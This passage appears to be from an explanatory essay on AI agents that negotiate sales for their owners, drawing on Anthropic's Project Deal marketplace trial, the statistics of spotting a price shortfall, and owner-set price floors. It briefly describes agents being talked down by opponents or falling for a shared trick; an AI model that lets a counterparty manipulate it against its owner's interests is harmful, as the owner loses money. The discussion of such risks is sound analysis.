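The difficulty is finding something to compare an outcome with. Anthropic's researchers could measure Haiku's disadvantage because they had seen different agents sell the same items. Its participants made fewer than three sales each in the market that counted. Suppose, for illustration, that prices for comparable items typically vary by about $10 for reasons unrelated to the agent. An owner would then need about 56 sales before a shortfall of $2.68 stood out clearly from chance:

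(2 · 10 / 2.68)² ≈ 56

A marketplace that pooled its records could collect that many in a day. But the comparison would still fail to detect a trick that every seller fell for, because the trick would make the typical price too low as well.

Checking outcomes also takes time that an agent may not have. A crewmate in *Among Us* learns for certain who the impostors were only when the game is over, and someone who sells houses through an agent may sell one only every ten years. For a single large deal, an owner can do more by limiting the loss in advance. The rug seller could tell his agent never to go below a certain price, and no opponent could talk the agent below it as long as the agent obeyed.

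*Project Deal* weakly suggests that such limits matter more than bargaining style. People who told their agents to bargain aggressively sold items for about $6 more, but almost all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they gave in their interviews. They may also have owned more valuable things, so the trial doesn't show that asking for more would have helped others.
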